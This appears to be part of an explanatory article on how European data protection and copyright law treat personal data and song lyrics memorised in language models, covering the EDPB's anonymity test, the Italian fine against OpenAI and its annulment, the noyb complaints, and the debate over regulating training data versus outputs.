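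The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, took a different view in December 2024. In the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), it accepts that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's weights, and that information can relate to a person even in a form that only a machine can read. But it doesn't treat every model as personal data. A model is anonymous, and therefore outside the GDPR, if both of these are insignificantly likely:

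- someone extracts personal data about the people in the training data directly from the model
- someone obtains such data by querying the model, whether deliberately or by accident.

This has to be true for every person in the training data and for any method that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. Some models can't meet this requirement, such as one fine-tuned to imitate a particular person's voice.

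If a developer trains a model unlawfully but can then show that it is anonymous, the EDPB considers that the earlier violation shouldn't affect the model's later use. If the model isn't anonymous, a company that deploys it has to check whether the developer trained it lawfully. In *Do LLMs actually store data?*, the law firm Simmons & Simmons expects such checks to take considerable effort.

Hamburg has since given up its original position. The HmbBfDI's annual report, *Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz 2025*, describes the EDPB's opinion as replacing the authority's own. The law scholar Paulina Jo Pesch reports in *AI hot mess* that, according to two people present, the head of the authority had already abandoned the view in a Cologne courtroom in May 2025. Some researchers go further than the EDPB. *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025)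 argues that language models are personal data, that people's rights extend to the information embedded in them, and that researchers should consider this before publishing a model online.

### What a developer would have to show

The EDPB sets no numerical threshold for "insignificant". It lists evidence that a regulator might consider, beginning with how the developer chose its sources and filtered out personal data. Records of these steps can show that less personal data went into the model, but not what the model did with the data that the filters missed.

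Test results are also limited evidence. The EDPB warns that passing tests against well-known attacks shows resistance only to those attacks. Even if a large random test extracts nothing, the model may still leak at a low rate. A low average rate isn't enough to meet the standard, because the standard applies to every person.

Refusals and output filters may make it less likely that a user obtains personal data through a chatbot. However, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) says that regulators should also consider direct access to the model, where filters don't help. The level of testing it expects can depend on who can use the model, so a company might need to test an internal tool less than weights that anyone can download.

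Differential privacy fits the EDPB's test best, and the EDPB singles out such techniques as crucial. A developer could present the proof, the values of ε and δ, and a code review showing that the software followed the procedure. But the test is about people, so a guarantee for each sequence, like VaultGemma's, might not be enough for someone named on many pages.

The burden of proof is on the developer. If a regulator can't confirm from the documents that the measures were effective, it can find that the developer has failed its duty to demonstrate compliance, even if nobody has extracted private information from the model. The difficulty of interpreting weights therefore counts against a developer that claims its model is anonymous.

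In practice, regulators may require less when a company doesn't claim anonymity. The HmbBfDI spent two years examining LLMoin, a text assistant for Hamburg's city administration. It judged the system's filters and standing instructions enough to limit the risk of extraction, because only a limited group of city employees could use the system. The authority also acknowledged that companies can hardly ever prove that a large language model was lawfully trained, since most of the training text comes from the open web.

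### Erasure and correction

Under the GDPR, people can ask a company to delete their personal data in certain circumstances, and to correct it if it is wrong. A company can easily do both in a database, but the only sure way to remove a text's effect on a language model is to retrain the model without it. Even then, the model may still produce the same fact.

Correction can be harder still, as two complaints by the Austrian privacy group noyb show. In April 2024, noyb complained that ChatGPT gave the wrong date of birth for a public figure. OpenAI had replied that it couldn't correct the date and could block it only by blocking everything else about the person. In March 2025, noyb complained on behalf of a Norwegian man whom ChatGPT had falsely described as the murderer of two of his children. The answer also contained true details, including his home town and the number of children he had.

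Deleting training data may not help in such cases, because the false statement may never have been in it. The International Center for Law and Economics (ICLE), an American think tank, points out that adding accurate information about a person might sometimes reduce errors, whereas removing information might not. It regards invented claims as closer to defamation than to a data leak. Pesch, by contrast, argues that anyone worried about models reproducing personal data should worry even more about false statements, because the GDPR also requires data to be accurate.

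In its privacy policy at the time of the first complaint, OpenAI warned that it might not be able to correct every error, and offered instead to remove the person's information from ChatGPT's output. Hamburg's authority accepted a similar solution for LLMoin, which uses a list of blocked names and details to carry out requests for deletion and correction. Blocking can keep users of one system from seeing the information, but it doesn't change the underlying model.

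Meta lets people object to training on their public posts and their conversations with its AI, but Pesch notes that an objection affects only later training. An objection also doesn't cover everything about the person who makes it. According to Meta's form, the company may train on a private message if someone in the chat shares it with Meta's AI.

King and Saade describe cases in which the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, demanded that companies delete their models as well as their data, because they had misled customers about how they would use the data. Deleting a model removes what its weights contain, as long as nobody else has a copy. King and Saade think regulators are unlikely to demand this for models trained on text from the public web, but that it is possible if a developer misuses its customers' chats.

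### The Italian fine

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024) reported that the Garante found OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying an adequate legal basis, and hadn't properly informed users. The Garante also cited weak age checks and OpenAI's failure to report an ordinary data breach, in which a fault let users see the titles of other people's conversations. None of the grounds required proof that the model had memorised anyone's details.

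The Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the fine on 18 March 2026, after OpenAI challenged it. According to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026), the court decided only that the Garante no longer had jurisdiction. A company with a main office in the EU answers chiefly to the authority of that country. Ireland's authority had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary in February 2024, nine months before the Garante issued its decision, so the case should have moved to Dublin.

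The court therefore didn't decide whether OpenAI had trained its models lawfully. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) describes the fine as the only final enforcement decision of its kind under the GDPR. The fine's annulment leaves developers with regulators' opinions but very little case law on what they must do. PPC Land also reports that Canadian regulators found in May 2026 that ChatGPT had collected users' personal data without valid consent from the start.

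Attempts to stop training before it starts have also failed. In May 2025, a German consumer group asked a Cologne court to prevent Meta from training its models on Facebook and Instagram posts. The court refused, and Meta began training four days later. A second German court dismissed a similar application in August because it saw no urgency. Pesch criticises the Cologne judges for giving too much weight to a one-page press release that the Irish authority had issued the night before the hearing. She proposes that companies first train and test models only for research, so that courts and regulators have evidence about leaks before a model is put into use.

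In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR to make clear that developers training AI can rely on "legitimate interest", a legal basis that doesn't require consent. The EDPB already accepts this basis if training is necessary for a lawful aim and people's rights don't outweigh that aim. The proposal would also narrow the definition of personal data, which could make it easier to argue that a model contains none. In April 2026, King and Saade described the proposal's future as uncertain.

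### Song lyrics and photographs

Courts have faced a similar question about copyright. In November 2025, a Munich court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters. ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics of nine songs, largely word for word, in response to simple prompts. The court concluded that the model's weights contained the lyrics and that this was itself a form of copying, even though the weights are only numbers. It rejected OpenAI's argument that its models don't store particular texts. OpenAI could still appeal the ruling.

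A week earlier, the High Court in London had ruled the other way in a case about photographs. The picture agency Getty Images argued that Stable Diffusion, Stability AI's image generator, was an "infringing copy" under English law. The judge disagreed because the model didn't store Getty's pictures. The two rulings conflict less than they seem to, because GEMA showed the Munich court lyrics that the model in that case had reproduced, while Getty didn't claim that the weights contained its photographs. Getty argued that creating the weights in the United Kingdom would have infringed copyright.

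The Munich ruling matters for privacy because it weakens Hamburg's argument about tokens. Lyrics also consist of fragments that mean little individually, yet the court found that the model contained them. By the same reasoning, a model could presumably contain a home address.

Proving that a model contains a person's address would usually be harder than proving that it contains popular song lyrics. Popular lyrics appear on many websites, which makes memorisation more likely, and the copyright owners know exactly what to look for. A private individual may not know which of their details were in the training data.

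The two kinds of law also protect different things. Copyright protects the way someone has expressed an idea, so a paraphrase of a song may be lawful, but a paraphrase of Alice's messages about her divorce still reveals her secret. Unlike copyright, the GDPR protects bare facts such as phone numbers, and it can also apply to guesses and false statements about a person. A developer could therefore prevent its model from ever repeating copyrighted text and still violate people's privacy.

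### What developers say

The technical documents that developers publish with their models describe efforts to reduce leaks. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, from August 2025, refers to filters that reduce the personal information in its training data, but it doesn't give the share they remove. Anthropic's card for Claude 4, from May 2025, lists removing duplicates as one of its data-cleaning methods. Google's report on Gemma 3 describes removing certain personal information, and Meta's on Llama 3 describes leaving out websites that contained a lot of it. None of these measures is a promise that the model won't reveal someone's details.

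Google and Meta have also published results from the standard extraction test. According to ICLE, leading models had extraction rates of about 1 to 4 per cent in recent evaluations. But it acknowledges that such tests use ordinary text, so they don't measure how easily someone could extract sensitive personal information.

VaultGemma is the clearest exception because Google published a mathematical guarantee and its exact terms. Outsiders can compare those terms with their own situation, which they can't do with a statement that filters "reduce" personal information.

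Privacy policies are often less informative than technical reports. King and Saade found that the major developers' policies left out or obscured important practices, although California requires them to be comprehensive. They found little information on whether developers remove identifying details from customers' chats before training on them, and at least two major chatbots had no way for users to opt out. Another California law requires developers to describe their training data, but King and Saade report that the resulting statements are short and vague, which they blame partly on the lack of specific penalties.

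### Should the law regulate training or outputs?

King and Saade argue that current ways of building large language models are fundamentally incompatible with the GDPR. Under two of its principles, companies should collect only the data they need and use it only for the purpose they stated. A developer that copies much of the public web to train a general-purpose model can hardly satisfy either. King and Saade want lawmakers to require developers to remove certain types of personal data before training, to use customers' chats only with explicit permission, and to disclose their data sources. They would also require limits on outputs, but only as an additional safeguard, because filters can't anticipate every private detail.

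ICLE argues that the law should deal with what models output and how people use that output. It points out that American privacy laws mostly apply to particular organisations and actions. For example, a hospital that uses a chatbot to disclose a patient's records may violate federal health privacy law, but that law doesn't usually cover a developer just because its training data included medical text. ICLE also considers memorised personal data too rare to justify treating a model's weights as stored records.

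The evidence that the problem is rare is weaker than ICLE suggests. ICLE cites the 2021 study of GPT-2, in which researchers confirmed 604 memorised passages among 600,000 outputs, or about 0.1 per cent. But the researchers checked only 1,800 of the outputs by hand, and about a third of those were memorised. The true share among all 600,000 could therefore be higher than 0.1 per cent, although the one-third rate can't be applied to all of them because the researchers picked the 1,800 for looking suspicious.

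ICLE also disagrees with King and Saade about which details are at risk. ICLE lists phone numbers among the predictable strings that models memorise easily, and considers one-off details about private people unlikely to appear. King and Saade say that uncommon, unpredictable text may be more likely to be memorised. A random phone number is unpredictable, and experiments have found that small models memorise some rare strings after a single appearance. Repetition still matters a great deal, so ICLE is probably right that people with many pages about them face a higher risk, but other people may still be at risk.

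ICLE's approach works best when a company runs the model itself, because the company can correct its filters after a complaint. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer can no longer control the outputs, and someone who extracts a stranger's address is unlikely to report it. Rules about training data would reduce that risk before release, but they wouldn't stop a model from inferring someone's illness from posts a user pastes into it. A rule about outputs could at least apply to the model's answer in that case.
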